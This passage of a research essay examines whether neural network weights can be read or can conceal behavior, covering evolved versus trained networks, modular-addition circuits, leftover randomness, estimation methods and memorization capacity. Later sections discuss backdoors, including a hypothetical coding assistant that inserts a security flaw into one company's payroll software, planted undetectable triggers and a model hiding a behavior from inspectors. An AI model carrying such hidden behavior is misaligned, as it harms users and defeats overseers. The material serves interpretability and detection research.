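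Gradient descent may not be the cause. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, when given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, produced much more bloated networks than the original users had. They suspect that the order of discovery matters more. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a face, so later changes could build on that symmetry. The copy was trained directly on the skull and apparently learned the two sides separately.

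The trained copy is also far from cryptographically obfuscated. It is obfuscated only in sense (c), that present methods can't read it. Even that is uncertain, because nobody has reported a determined attempt to read it. Its complete behavior fits in one picture, so a rare exception could hardly go unnoticed.

### Steering training toward order

Later experiments suggest that gradient descent can find more orderly weights when guided toward them. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of an evolved network, randomized the remaining weights and trained them. Many of the resulting internal patterns were symmetric, but the retrained network was less orderly than the original.

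They also tried removing units that responded almost identically to others in the same layer, then retraining. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its internal patterns clearer. To measure order, they changed each weight slightly and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks pruned by the new method scored above zero on all three pictures, while networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero. The score peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture and fell quickly on either side.

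Do and colleagues offer a theory of why order is rare. For a function built from P simple parts, in a network with L layers of W units, they bound the orderly share of all the settings that fit by

W! / ((W − P)! × W^(P(L − 1))).

With three parts and three layers, the bound is 0.07 percent for a width of 10 and about 0.0001 percent for a width of 100. If this were right, a random draw from a large network would almost always be disorderly.

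But the theory has a serious weakness, because it defines a network as orderly only if each unit has few nonzero incoming weights. When weights can take any value, settings in which some of them are exactly zero have no volume, so the orderly share is zero by definition in all but the narrowest networks. Do and colleagues also argue that orderly solutions are flatter, meaning that small changes to the weights do less harm, which would normally give these solutions more volume. So it remains open whether orderly or disorderly settings dominate in large networks.

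Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, steer training more directly. A second, small network compresses each hidden unit's pattern of responses, to just two numbers in one version, and then tries to reconstruct it. Training penalizes the main network for the reconstruction errors, so the main network has to fit the data using patterns that are easy to compress. The small network learns only from the responses it already reconstructs best, which discourages it from adapting to the irregular ones. With this penalty, gradient descent produced a network that draws nearly the same butterfly but has visibly more regular internals.

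These results fit the objection well, because adding a reward for order changes the implementation but barely changes the function. However, a person may not be able to understand a pattern that a small network can compress.

Changing how the search proceeds can help too. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which AI models did the breeding. When the researchers changed single weights in one of the resulting skull networks, most of the pictures still resembled skulls. But no weight neatly controlled the mouth or eyes, so this network fell between the human-bred skull and its trained copy.

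Two networks with the same outputs may also behave differently after further training, depending on their internal order. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained the networks further on variations of the pictures, such as a skull with an opening mouth, and the evolved networks were better at retaining what they had learned.

### Two ways to add on a clock

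Modular addition has an agreed method that a reader could look for, which the drawing networks lack, so it is a better test of whether gradient descent finds readable implementations. Adding modulo 12 works like adding hours on a clock, so 9 + 7 gives 4. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer had learned to add modulo 113.

The network places each number on a circle and adds angles. On a 12-hour dial, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 7 is at 210. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0 and −1 for the 9, and −0.87 and −0.5 for the 7. It combines them using a rule from school trigonometry:

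cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B.

This gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5. The matching rule for the sine gives 0.87. The angle with this cosine and sine is 120 degrees, or 4 o'clock.

The network chooses an answer by scoring each candidate with the cosine of its angular distance from the result. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbors score 0.87 on a 12-hour dial and 0.998 on a dial with 113 numbers. Because these scores are so close, the network uses several circles at once, and the numbers advance at a different speed on each. The table adds a second circle on which each hour moves the hand by 150 degrees.

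| Candidate for 9 + 7 | First circle | Second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Nanda and colleagues found that their main network used five such circles. To check the explanation, they deleted parts of the computation and found that the network needed those five circles but very little else.

Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that networks trained on the same task can use a different method. They called the method above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. In the Pizza, the network finds the midpoint of the two numbers on the dial. The midpoint of 9 and 7 lies in the direction of 8, and twice 8 is 16, which is 4 on the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and twice 2 is also 4. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8,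 so the network only has to recognize which line the midpoint is on.

The method fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other, such as 11 and 5, because their midpoint is the center of the dial, which lies on every line. With an odd modulus such as 113, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close and give a weak signal. Additional circles compensate for this, because numbers that are almost opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. This weakness also helps identify the method, because a Pizza network's scores depend on how far apart the two numbers are, unlike a Clock network's.

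Small changes in a network's design or starting weights could determine which of the two methods it learned. Some networks used both in parallel, and others used more complicated procedures. An analyst who had read one network could have been wrong to assume that the next worked the same way, even though both networks gave the same answers.

In 2025, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that these networks all follow one general strategy. Each group of units narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network picks the candidate that fits every set. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible, for example, to identify a number from 0 to 11 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. If McCracken and colleagues are right, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways to carry out the same strategy.

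Modular addition is encouraging for the argument from simplicity, because ordinary training found a compact method and people managed to read it. But it is close to a best case, since mathematicians already knew the trigonometry and there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. The orderly solution can also take a long time to appear. In one run by Sheppard and colleagues, a transformer learning to divide modulo 97 fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to get new ones right. Their penalty for irregular patterns cut the typical number of steps by a factor of about 12.

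### How far a simple goal constrains the machinery

A network's weights have to contain enough to produce its behavior, so they can't be much simpler than that behavior, but the goal of producing it doesn't prevent them from being far more complicated. The goal of drawing a particular skull led to both an orderly network and a patchwork, and you couldn't tell from the picture which network had drawn it.

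A network can also implement one rule as many separate ones. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to add up some pencils, pens and erasers, and it was right all three times. It was wrong all three times when they asked about chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the model had no single procedure for adding things up. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but we can't tell from correct answers alone whether it had learned a general procedure or only enough special cases to cover the question.

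The same could happen to a goal such as "keep the user's data private". A model might have one rule for emails and another for files, and the rules might agree throughout training but not in some new situation. A bias toward simple functions makes this less likely, because a goal that changes with the situation is a more complex function than one that doesn't. But the bias doesn't make a model less likely to have separate rules that always agree. Those rules would be harmless at first, but a later update could change one without the other.

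A simple goal gives a reader a short hypothesis to test. For modular addition, a computer can run the network on all 12,769 inputs to confirm that it makes no mistakes. A model that accepts any text has too many inputs to check this way, so a reader would have to prove from the weights that the hypothesis holds for every input. In the worst case, there may be no short proof, even if the hypothesis is true.

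## Random numbers left over from the start of training

Gradient descent starts from random weights, and some of the randomness usually remains after training. This randomness could make even a simple function hard to read off the weights, though no one meant to hide it. A proof about the trained network has to account for all of its weights, including whatever is still random.

### Why the starting values survive

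Training may need to move each weight only slightly. Consider a unit that adds up 10,000 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1. A developer would typically give it random starting weights of about 0.01 or −0.01. Their contributions mostly cancel, so the sum is usually around 1 or −1. To raise the sum by 1 for a particular set of inputs, gradient descent can shift every weight by 0.0001 in the direction that helps, because the shifts add up. Each weight stays within 1 percent of where it started. With *n* inputs, the required shift is about 1/√*n* of a weight's size, so this fraction shrinks as networks get wider.

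This is a minimum, and real networks often change more. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues, who named training with such small changes "lazy" in 2018, found that standard image networks did worse when they had to learn this way.

Randomness also survives wherever the loss doesn't depend on it. Suppose a network outputs *ux* + *vx*, the correct output is 3*x*, and the weights start at *u* = 0.9 and *v* = −0.4. Both weights affect the output equally, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount and stops at 2.15 and 0.85. Their sum is now 3, but their difference is still 1.3, as it was at the start. A network with far more weights than it needs has a great many combinations of weights that, like this difference, don't affect the loss.

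Weight decay slowly erases the random values that weights start with. At a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, which are typical for language models, each step shrinks every weight by 0.003 percent. After 100,000 steps, about 5 percent of a starting value remains if nothing else has changed it. But training also adds randomness, because each step uses a different random batch of examples. The noise in a large model's finished weights may therefore come more from the order of the data than from the starting values.

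### How much of a network looks random

The weights between two layers form a table of numbers, or matrix. Any matrix is a sum of components, each of which detects one pattern in the incoming signals and writes one pattern to the outgoing ones. A component's strength is called its singular value. If the matrix entries are independent random numbers, the singular values follow a known distribution. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix whose entries have a typical size of 0.032, the singular values range from 0 to about 2, so a value of 5 would suggest that training had added something.

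In 2022, Matthias Thamm and colleagues applied this test to trained networks. Most singular values followed the random prediction, and only the components with the largest values clearly differed from noise. Members of the same group later studied transformers and found that the smallest singular values also departed from the prediction. Removing components whose singular values departed from it, whether large or small, hurt language models far more than removing components from the random-looking middle of the range.

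The test can also miss things that training has learned. By a standard theorem about noisy matrices, adding a single pattern of strength 5 to the matrix above produces a singular value of about 5.2, but adding one of strength below 1 leaves the largest singular value at about 2, the same as with no pattern. Leftover randomness can therefore hide a weak pattern from a general search like this one, but someone who knew or guessed the pattern could check for it directly. At a strength of 0.5, that check would give about 0.5, while noise alone would typically give a result within about 0.03 of zero.

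Compressing trained networks gives another measure of the noise. In 2022, Elias Frantar and colleagues took language models with about 175 billion weights and rounded each weight from 16 bits to 3 or 4. The models lost little accuracy, so about three quarters of the stored bits contribute almost nothing to measured performance. Frantar and Dan Alistarh then set at least half the weights in models of that size to zero and adjusted the others to compensate, again with little loss. Some of the discarded information may not be random leftovers, because a network can also tolerate small errors in numbers that training did set.

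### A network that becomes simpler late in training

This noise makes it hard to measure how complex a network is. If you compress the raw weights like any other file, random digits take up nearly all the space. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) developed a way to remove the noise before compressing. They trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113, using 20 to 30 percent of all possible problems as training examples. Such networks often memorize the examples first and learn to solve new problems only much later, which researchers call grokking.

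The stripping procedure has four steps:

1. Split each weight matrix into components and drop the weakest ones, if this makes the description shorter.
2. Round the remaining numbers to multiples of a fixed step. With a step of 0.05, for example, 0.137 becomes 0.15.
3. Check that the loss on the training data has changed by less than a set allowance.
4. Compress the result with an ordinary file-compression program and record its size.

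A search over different cut-offs and step sizes then finds the smallest file that passes the check. These files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler approaches.

The size of the unstripped files barely changed during training. After stripping, the size rose while a network memorized its examples, peaked, and fell as the network began to solve new problems. The size fell only in networks trained with weight decay or a similar pressure. The others memorized the examples, stayed complex and never learned the general rule. DeMoss and colleagues also tried a penalty that pushes each matrix to rely on few components, and it produced the smallest files.

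These results support the simplicity argument more directly than most, because they concern the weights as well as the outputs. Under pressure to use less of the network's capacity, gradient descent replaced a bulky implementation with a compact one. But the two networks gave different answers to new problems, so they computed different functions. The experiment doesn't show whether training would also replace a bulky implementation with a compact one that computes the same function.

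One weakness of the check in step 3 is its large allowance, which was a full unit of loss in the main results. For a network that had been nearly certain of every training answer, this would let the typical probability of the correct answer fall to about 37 percent. The rise and fall also appeared with other allowances, so this may not matter much.

The other weakness, which matters more for obfuscation, is that the procedure treats anything that makes little difference on the training data as noise. If a network had a special response to some input that never came up in training, stripping could delete the weights responsible without changing the measured loss. Rounding and pruning have the same weakness. DeMoss and colleagues point out that no general procedure can decide whether a piece of information is random, so any practical method needs a rule of this kind for what to discard.

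### What noise does to a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) encountered this noise in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, when they tried to prove that networks work. They trained 151 single-layer transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92 percent of the time.

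These networks learned a simple method. Each one gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next number down, then copies whichever number gets the most. The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Gross and colleagues wrote shorter proofs that use the explanation above to skip most of that work, and that assume the worst about anything it leaves out.

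| What the proof does | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Groups inputs further and assumes the worst case in each group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also avoids multiplying out two of the matrix products | 2 million | 28.3% |

Much of the difficulty came from the matrix that sets the attention scores, which is a product of four smaller matrices. Its strongest component, with a strength of about 7,800, carries the rule "prefer larger numbers". The next strongest is only about 13. After the researchers removed the main components, the rest of the four matrices looked like random numbers. Multiplied together, these remainders changed the difference between two attention scores by at most about 2.

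Finding out how much the errors in the four matrices reinforce one another requires the full multiplication. A short proof has to avoid that multiplication, so it must allow for the most the errors could reinforce one another. One way of calculating this limit gave 47, and another that takes less computation gave 2,670. A better method brought it down to 5.7 for one network, but the version of that method that takes the least computation gave 97.

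The limits are so high because they assume that the strongest pattern each matrix writes is exactly the strongest pattern the next one detects. This almost never happens in random matrices. Similarly, someone who takes 100 steps, each forward or backward at random, could end up 100 steps from the start but will usually end up within about 10.

Treating the remainders as random gives a much closer estimate of the largest difference than the limits of 47 and 2,670 do. When Gross and colleagues replaced the remainders with random numbers, the largest difference averaged 1.31, about 30 percent below the true figure of 1.85 for the network they were studying. The limits were too high by factors of over 20 and over 1,000. However, the true figure was further from 1.31 than chance would explain, so the remainders contained some structure. The researchers suspect that training allowed larger errors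 among the larger numbers, where errors do less harm.

This is a serious problem for proofs about the networks but a much smaller one for understanding them. The researchers understood the networks' method but lacked a short argument that the small errors don't accumulate. They suspect that in many cases no such argument exists, and suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens.

### Estimating an average without running the network

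ARC has tested this approach on untrained networks, whose weights are still at their random starting values. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain layered network, over random inputs. The usual way to do this is to run the network on many inputs and average the outputs. ARC's method instead computes the estimate from the network's weights, without running the network.

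It works by passing summary statistics from layer to layer. Suppose two units each receive a sum that follows the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, and replace negative values with zero. Each unit's output then has a mean of exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and a variance of about 0.34. If the next unit computes twice the first output minus the second, its sum has a mean of 2 × 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.40. If the two outputs are independent, the sum's variance is 4 × 0.34 + 0.34 = 1.70. If we treat this sum as another bell curve, the unit's average output after it replaces negative values with zero is about 0.74.

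The true answer is 0.65. The estimate is too high because the sum of two such outputs has a lopsided distribution instead of a bell curve. A sum of hundreds of outputs is much closer to a bell curve, so the estimate improves with width. To correct for the remaining difference, Wu and colleagues also track higher-order statistics called cumulants. The mean is the first cumulant, and variances and covariances make up the second. The third measures lopsidedness and is zero for a perfect bell curve. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width *n*, its average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^K.

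The memory and computation needed grow quickly as the method tracks more cumulants. For 256 units, the full table of third cumulants has 256^3, or about 17 million, entries. But the table has a regular structure, so the method can store it as factors whose total number of entries grows only as the square of the width. To reach a small average squared error ε² in a network of width *n*, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², while the best version of ARC's method takes time proportional to only *n*/ε². The proof covers a fixed number of layers and a restricted class of activation functions.

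The researchers also tested the method on networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and the usual ReLU activation function. It was more accurate than sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. At some budgets, it matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. These figures count arithmetic operations, but ARC's unoptimized code often takes longer to run than sampling.

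The advantage was even larger for rare events. In one test, the researchers estimated how often an output unit's signal exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. The typical error was under 30 percent even for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, which 5,695 samples would almost always miss.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* states that its method's main limit is its reliance on random weights. Training can make particular high-order statistics important, and the method would have no way to identify which ones to track unless, as ARC hopes, it could follow the network through training. The method's advantage over sampling also shrank with depth, from around 1,000-fold with two hidden layers to between 10-fold and 100-fold with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

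### An open contest on deeper networks

In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited the public to outperform ARC's methods. ARC admitted that these methods "break down as the depth grows" but was confident that they could be improved. Contestants could use any method, including sampling.

The networks in the first phase had 32 layers of 256 units. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a survey by a participant, jamesrahenry (2026), reports that one team's improved version of the cumulant method cut the error at the last layer by 77 percent, but that this was still about eight times the error of a carefully spaced set of sample inputs. It also reports that another contestant gave an estimator the true means and covariances, which are the first two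 cumulants, at every layer of these deep networks and found that this would have been good enough only for about fifth place.

For the second phase, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 units, to give cumulant methods a better chance, and this worked. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a cumulant estimator that scored about 200 times better than pure sampling on a scale that combines error with computation. The estimator ranked only about tenth on the public leaderboard in September. The leaders had slightly lower errors and used around 40 percent less computation, but they had not yet published their methods.

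According to the same report, the estimator needs more computation for deeper networks because it has to track every layer's contribution. Each layer adds some lopsidedness, which all the later layers transform. Leaving out even one layer's contribution roughly quadrupled the final error.

The ratio of width to depth seems to be what matters. It was 8 in the first phase and 64 in the second. GPT-3 had 96 layers with a width of 12,288, a ratio of 128. If the pattern carried over, random weights in a network of that shape would be fairly easy to average over. But GPT-3 is a transformer rather than a plain layered network, and training has changed its weights.

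### Random and pseudorandom weights

Averaging works because random weights have no special relationship to one another or to the question. A computer generates the starting weights from a short seed, so they are only pseudorandom, but this makes no practical difference because nothing else in the network depends on how the generator works.

It would matter if the network turned random-looking weights into something organized. In a footnote, ARC mentions a model that begins by computing a one-way function of its own weights. If the rest of the model then used the results as its real weights, the stored weights could look like noise while the results formed a carefully arranged program. An estimate that averaged over the stored weights as if they were random would then be badly wrong.

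Ordinary training is very unlikely to create this. It would have to find stored weights that the one-way function turns into a useful program. That means inverting the function, and one-way functions are hard to invert by any efficient procedure, including gradient descent. Trial and error could get a few bits right, but 20 chosen bits would take about a million attempts and 128 bits about 10^38. If training didn't favor particular outputs of the function, they would look random too, and averaging over them would be safe.

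A designer can avoid the search by starting from the secret. In the known method of planting undetectable behavior in networks of cosine units, which Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues published in 2022, the designer picks starting weights that contain a hidden pattern but that no efficient test can distinguish from ordinary random numbers. The designer then trains the network honestly. Anyone who knows the pattern can change the network's answer by slightly altering the input. An ordinary random seed would almost never produce such a pattern.

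A more realistic concern is that training leaves faint structure in numbers that otherwise look random, as it did in the remainders that Gross and colleagues studied. This structure could matter for a rare input and still be too weak to show up in the singular values, even though it is not a cryptographic secret.

Random weights can also make a function hard to learn from examples. In 2020, Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi proved, under a hardness assumption, that no efficient algorithm can learn most networks with random weights and a single hidden layer if it must work for every distribution of inputs. This result applies to someone who sees only inputs and outputs, whereas someone who has the weights already has the function and can estimate its average output by ARC's method.

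In Christiano's puzzle about random networks, an average correctly predicts roughly how many inputs make every output negative, but it doesn't help anyone find such an input or show that a particular network has none.

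## Memorized knowledge as a place where behavior could hide

Most experiments on simplicity bias use tasks with one short rule. But a language model's training text mentions millions of people, places, books and programs, and no short rule gives facts such as the year a particular museum opened. To predict such text well, a network has to store each fact separately.

A preference for simplicity doesn't keep a network from memorizing facts, because storing a fact can save far more bits than it takes up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits to store, since there are roughly 500 plausible years. If the year appears in 1,000 training passages, storing it can save up to 9 bits each time, or up to 9,000 in total. The ideal compressor that Marty and colleagues compared their networks with would store the year too. So even if training favors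 simplicity as strongly as the argument requires, a good language model should contain an enormous amount of detail with little pattern to it, and a harmful behavior might go unnoticed in that detail.

### How much a parameter can store

Researchers measure storage in bits per parameter. The parameters are the weights and a few similar adjustable numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used facts about invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun. Choosing one of 67,200 dates takes 16 bits, and choosing one of 200 cities takes 7.6. The six choices together take about 48 bits, not counting the name.

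Allen-Zhu and Li wrote these facts out as English sentences and trained networks of many sizes on up to 20 million biographies. From each network's accuracy, they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored. This minimum was close to 2 bits per parameter for almost every design after the networks had seen each fact about 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after 100 times. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce the capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

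Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained networks on meaningless data: random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token takes 11 bits and a sequence takes 704. If a trained network's predictions make it possible to encode a sequence in 4 bits, the network has stored the other 700. Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits across all sequences and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.9 million parameters stored 25 million bits, the equivalent of about 36,000 complete sequences. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

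Later measurements vary more. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds only 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels in another family of transformers. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form "subject, relation, object" and looked for the smallest network that could learn each set perfectly. The number of facts grew exponentially with the network's width. Across all their parameters, the larger networks stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. Capacity seems far higher if only the main layer is counted, since a network with 4,617 parameters there learned 49,920 facts, but 99 percent of that network's parameters were in a table with a row of numbers for every entity.

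| Study | What the networks memorized | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about invented people, seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | The same kind of facts, seen 100 times | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences of tokens | 3.5 to 3.6 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, in the larger networks | 2.04 to 2.19 |

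These figures are best read as lower limits, because better training might have stored more. They also come from networks much smaller than today's leading models, and the evidence for large models is less direct. Li asked 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, 1,400 factual questions, some about very obscure subjects. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size, although they were much better at reasoning. This is what we would expect if developers can find more compact ways to implement skills but not to store facts.

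### Room for a hidden behavior

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can hold 2 × 10^12 bits, or 250 gigabytes. If a harmful behavior took 10^5 bits to describe, which is about four pages of text and 50 times as much as the 2,000-bit cipher considered earlier, it would fill one part in 20 million of that capacity.

Nobody could detect this by measuring the total amount a model has stored. In a model of this size, the difference between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per parameter is 10^11 bits, enough for a million such behaviors.

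A model could also acquire the behavior after its initial training. Developers often adapt a model by training a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports capacities of up to 2 bits per parameter, again as a lower limit. At that rate, an adapter with 50,000 parameters could hold 100,000 bits.

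Training puts some pressure on a network not to store useless content, because its capacity is limited. Morris and colleagues found that networks trained on ordinary text memorize individual passages until their capacity is full. With more text than that, they retain less about each passage and more about general patterns. Large models train on far more text than they could store, so a behavior that takes 10^5 bits to store would have to displace something useful, such as 11,000 founding years. But if the displaced facts were among the rarest in the data, losing them would barely change the average loss.

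### Behaviors built from existing knowledge

The figure of 10^5 bits is too high for many behaviors because it is the length of a description that starts from nothing. The conditional description length of *x* given *y*, written K(*x* | *y*), is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when given *y* as input. Morris and colleagues use this idea to separate memorization from skill. They imagine a training example that gives all 31 digits of 2^100. A model that can do the multiplication needs almost no additional information to produce those digits, so Morris and colleagues don't count them as memorized.

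The same reasoning applies to harmful behavior. For example, a coding assistant might insert a well-known security flaw whenever it works on one company's payroll software. Describing this behavior from scratch would require explaining a programming language, the flaw, payroll software and the company, which might take millions of bits. If the model already stores this knowledge, the description only has to point to the relevant parts. Picking one item out of ten billion takes 33 bits, so pointing to the flaw, the type of software and the company takes about 100. The rule that connects them might take another 100 bits.

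If M is the model without the behavior and B is the behavior, then

K(M, B) ≤ K(M) + K(B | M) + small terms.

For a trillion-parameter model, the first term on the right might be around 10^12 bits and the second only 200. A penalty on the total would hardly distinguish the model with the behavior from the one without it.

If each extra bit halved a program's probability, a behavior that added 200 bits and made no difference during training would still be extremely unlikely. But the payroll behavior would be worth including if it saved a little over 200 bits across all of training, whereas a version built from scratch would have to save millions.

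Reusing knowledge can also help someone trying to read the model. If the behavior depends on the model's usual representation of the company, a reader who has located that representation can check what else depends on it. But a reader who doesn't already suspect that this company is involved would have to check a vast number of other representations too.

A capable enough model could also be the designer, working out for itself how to hide a behavior from anyone who inspects its weights.

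### Sixteen secret strings

These calculations show that a hidden behavior would fit, but not that ordinary training can produce content that is hard to find. In June 2026, researchers tested whether it can, using small networks. They trained each network to answer "yes" to 16 secret bit strings and "no" to all others, then tried to recover the secret strings from the trained network without looking at its training data.

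The task is simple by most of the measures discussed earlier. With 28-bit strings, a list of all the secrets takes only 448 bits, and almost every input gets the same answer.

The researchers used two kinds of training data. In the easy version, half of the examples were secrets and half were random strings, which usually differ from every secret in many places. In the hard version, half were random strings, and the researchers made the rest by copying a secret and flipping each bit with a small probability. The correct answer for a copy was "yes" only if none of its bits had been flipped.

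Most of the recovery methods searched for inputs that raised the network's output. The most successful ones started with a string and changed one bit at a time, keeping each change that raised the output. When no single change helped, some tried changing two bits at once. Other methods used gradients to choose the changes, as common attacks on language models do. For some networks, the researchers also read candidate strings from the weights, treating a positive weight as a 1 and a negative weight as a 0.

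Each method could use about 2 percent of the computation needed to try all 2^28 (about 268 million) inputs. With the same amount of computation, random guessing would find about 0.3 of the 16 secrets. The table shows how many secrets the best method recovered on average. Each range covers networks with four different activation functions.

| Hidden layers | Random "no" examples | Near-miss "no" examples |
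|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.75 to 16 | 12.75 to 16 |
| 2 | 13.75 to 16 | 0.25 to 4.25 |
| 3 | 9.5 to 14.5 | 0.25 to 2 |

Poor learning of the secrets did not cause the failures in the last two rows. The researchers checked every possible input, and in all the networks with two or three layers and near-miss examples, every secret scored higher than every non-secret string.

The likely explanation is that random "no" examples let a network give higher scores to strings that resemble a secret, because such strings almost never come up in training. A search can then find the secret by changing one bit at a time and keeping the changes that raise the score. Training on near misses teaches the network to give a low score to a string with even one wrong bit, so the score no longer guides the search. With one layer, the secrets were still easy to recover, perhaps because so few steps separate the weights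 from the input.

The researchers also trained a second network to read the weights of the first. This weight reader was a 16-layer transformer that received the weights attached to each unit and produced a ranked list of likely secrets. They trained it on thousands of small networks whose secrets they knew, then tested it on networks outside the training set.

In three-layer networks with 64-bit secrets, the reader's first 16 guesses included an average of 1.82 of the 16 secrets, and its first 1,024 included 3.28. Reading strings directly from the weights found 1.51, and improving those strings one bit at a time raised this to 1.68. The other searches found almost none. The reader did worse on 34-bit secrets in narrower three-layer networks, where its first 1,024 guesses included only 0.04 secrets on average. It also did worse than the bit-by-bit search on one-layer networks.

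These gains are modest, but they show that the weights reveal something about the secrets. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 strings of 64 bits, so 1,024 blind guesses would essentially never include a secret. Some secrets were much more exposed than others. In a typical network, the reader reduced the uncertainty from 64 bits to about 12 for the most exposed secret, but only to about 58 for the least exposed.

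These networks had no cipher to build, so the defender's reply that half a cipher does not lower the loss does not apply to them. Partial progress in recognizing the secrets presumably did lower the loss, and training still ended with content that the available methods could not extract. Nobody designed the weights to hide anything, although the researchers did choose near misses partly to make the search harder. Many ordinary tasks, such as telling apart people with almost the same name, involve similar examples.

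The result does not prove that the secrets are infeasible to find. The researchers tried a limited set of methods with little compute, and a better method may exist. For 28-bit strings, trying every input works. Anyone with the training data could also find the strings there. Recognizing 16 arbitrary strings is also a toy problem. A language model's behavior usually depends on meaning, so many different inputs might trigger it, and a search would have more chances to find one.

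### Separating memorized text from reasoning

One way to handle a large store of memorized knowledge is to separate it from the rest of the model without reading every item. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) do this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* by measuring curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

A memorized passage often depends on a precise setting of the weights, so the loss on that passage has high curvature in some directions. But these directions differ from one passage to the next. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one example in 1,000 and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every example. The average curvature is 0.1 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Averaged over a lot of text, directions that matter for only one passage therefore have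 much less curvature than directions that matter for many.

Merullo and colleagues split weight matrices into components and ranked the components by an estimate of this average. They then removed the flattest ones from three layers of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and compared the model's scores before and after to find out what it had lost.

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
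|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95 to 106% |
| Questions with the answer in a supplied text | 93 to 99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74 to 86% |
| Mathematics | 66 to 74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3 to 16% |

Before the edit, the model completed 99.9 percent of a set of historical quotations exactly. Afterwards it completed 16.1 percent, even though the researchers hadn't used those quotations to choose the edit. A competing method, which learns from a list of passages to suppress, left 60 percent of the quotations intact. Both methods made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

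The separation between memory and reasoning is a matter of degree. In one word problem, the edited model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added these up to 220 instead of 260. The edit also reduced accuracy more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 percent, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether the flat directions contain memorized sums or precise mechanisms for arithmetic that few inputs use.

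A hidden behavior whose trigger almost never occurs should contribute little to the average curvature, so removing flat components might disable it without anyone having to find it. Nobody seems to have tested this on a hidden behavior, and the model would also lose many facts and some of its ability to do arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues also warn that removed memories may return after further training.

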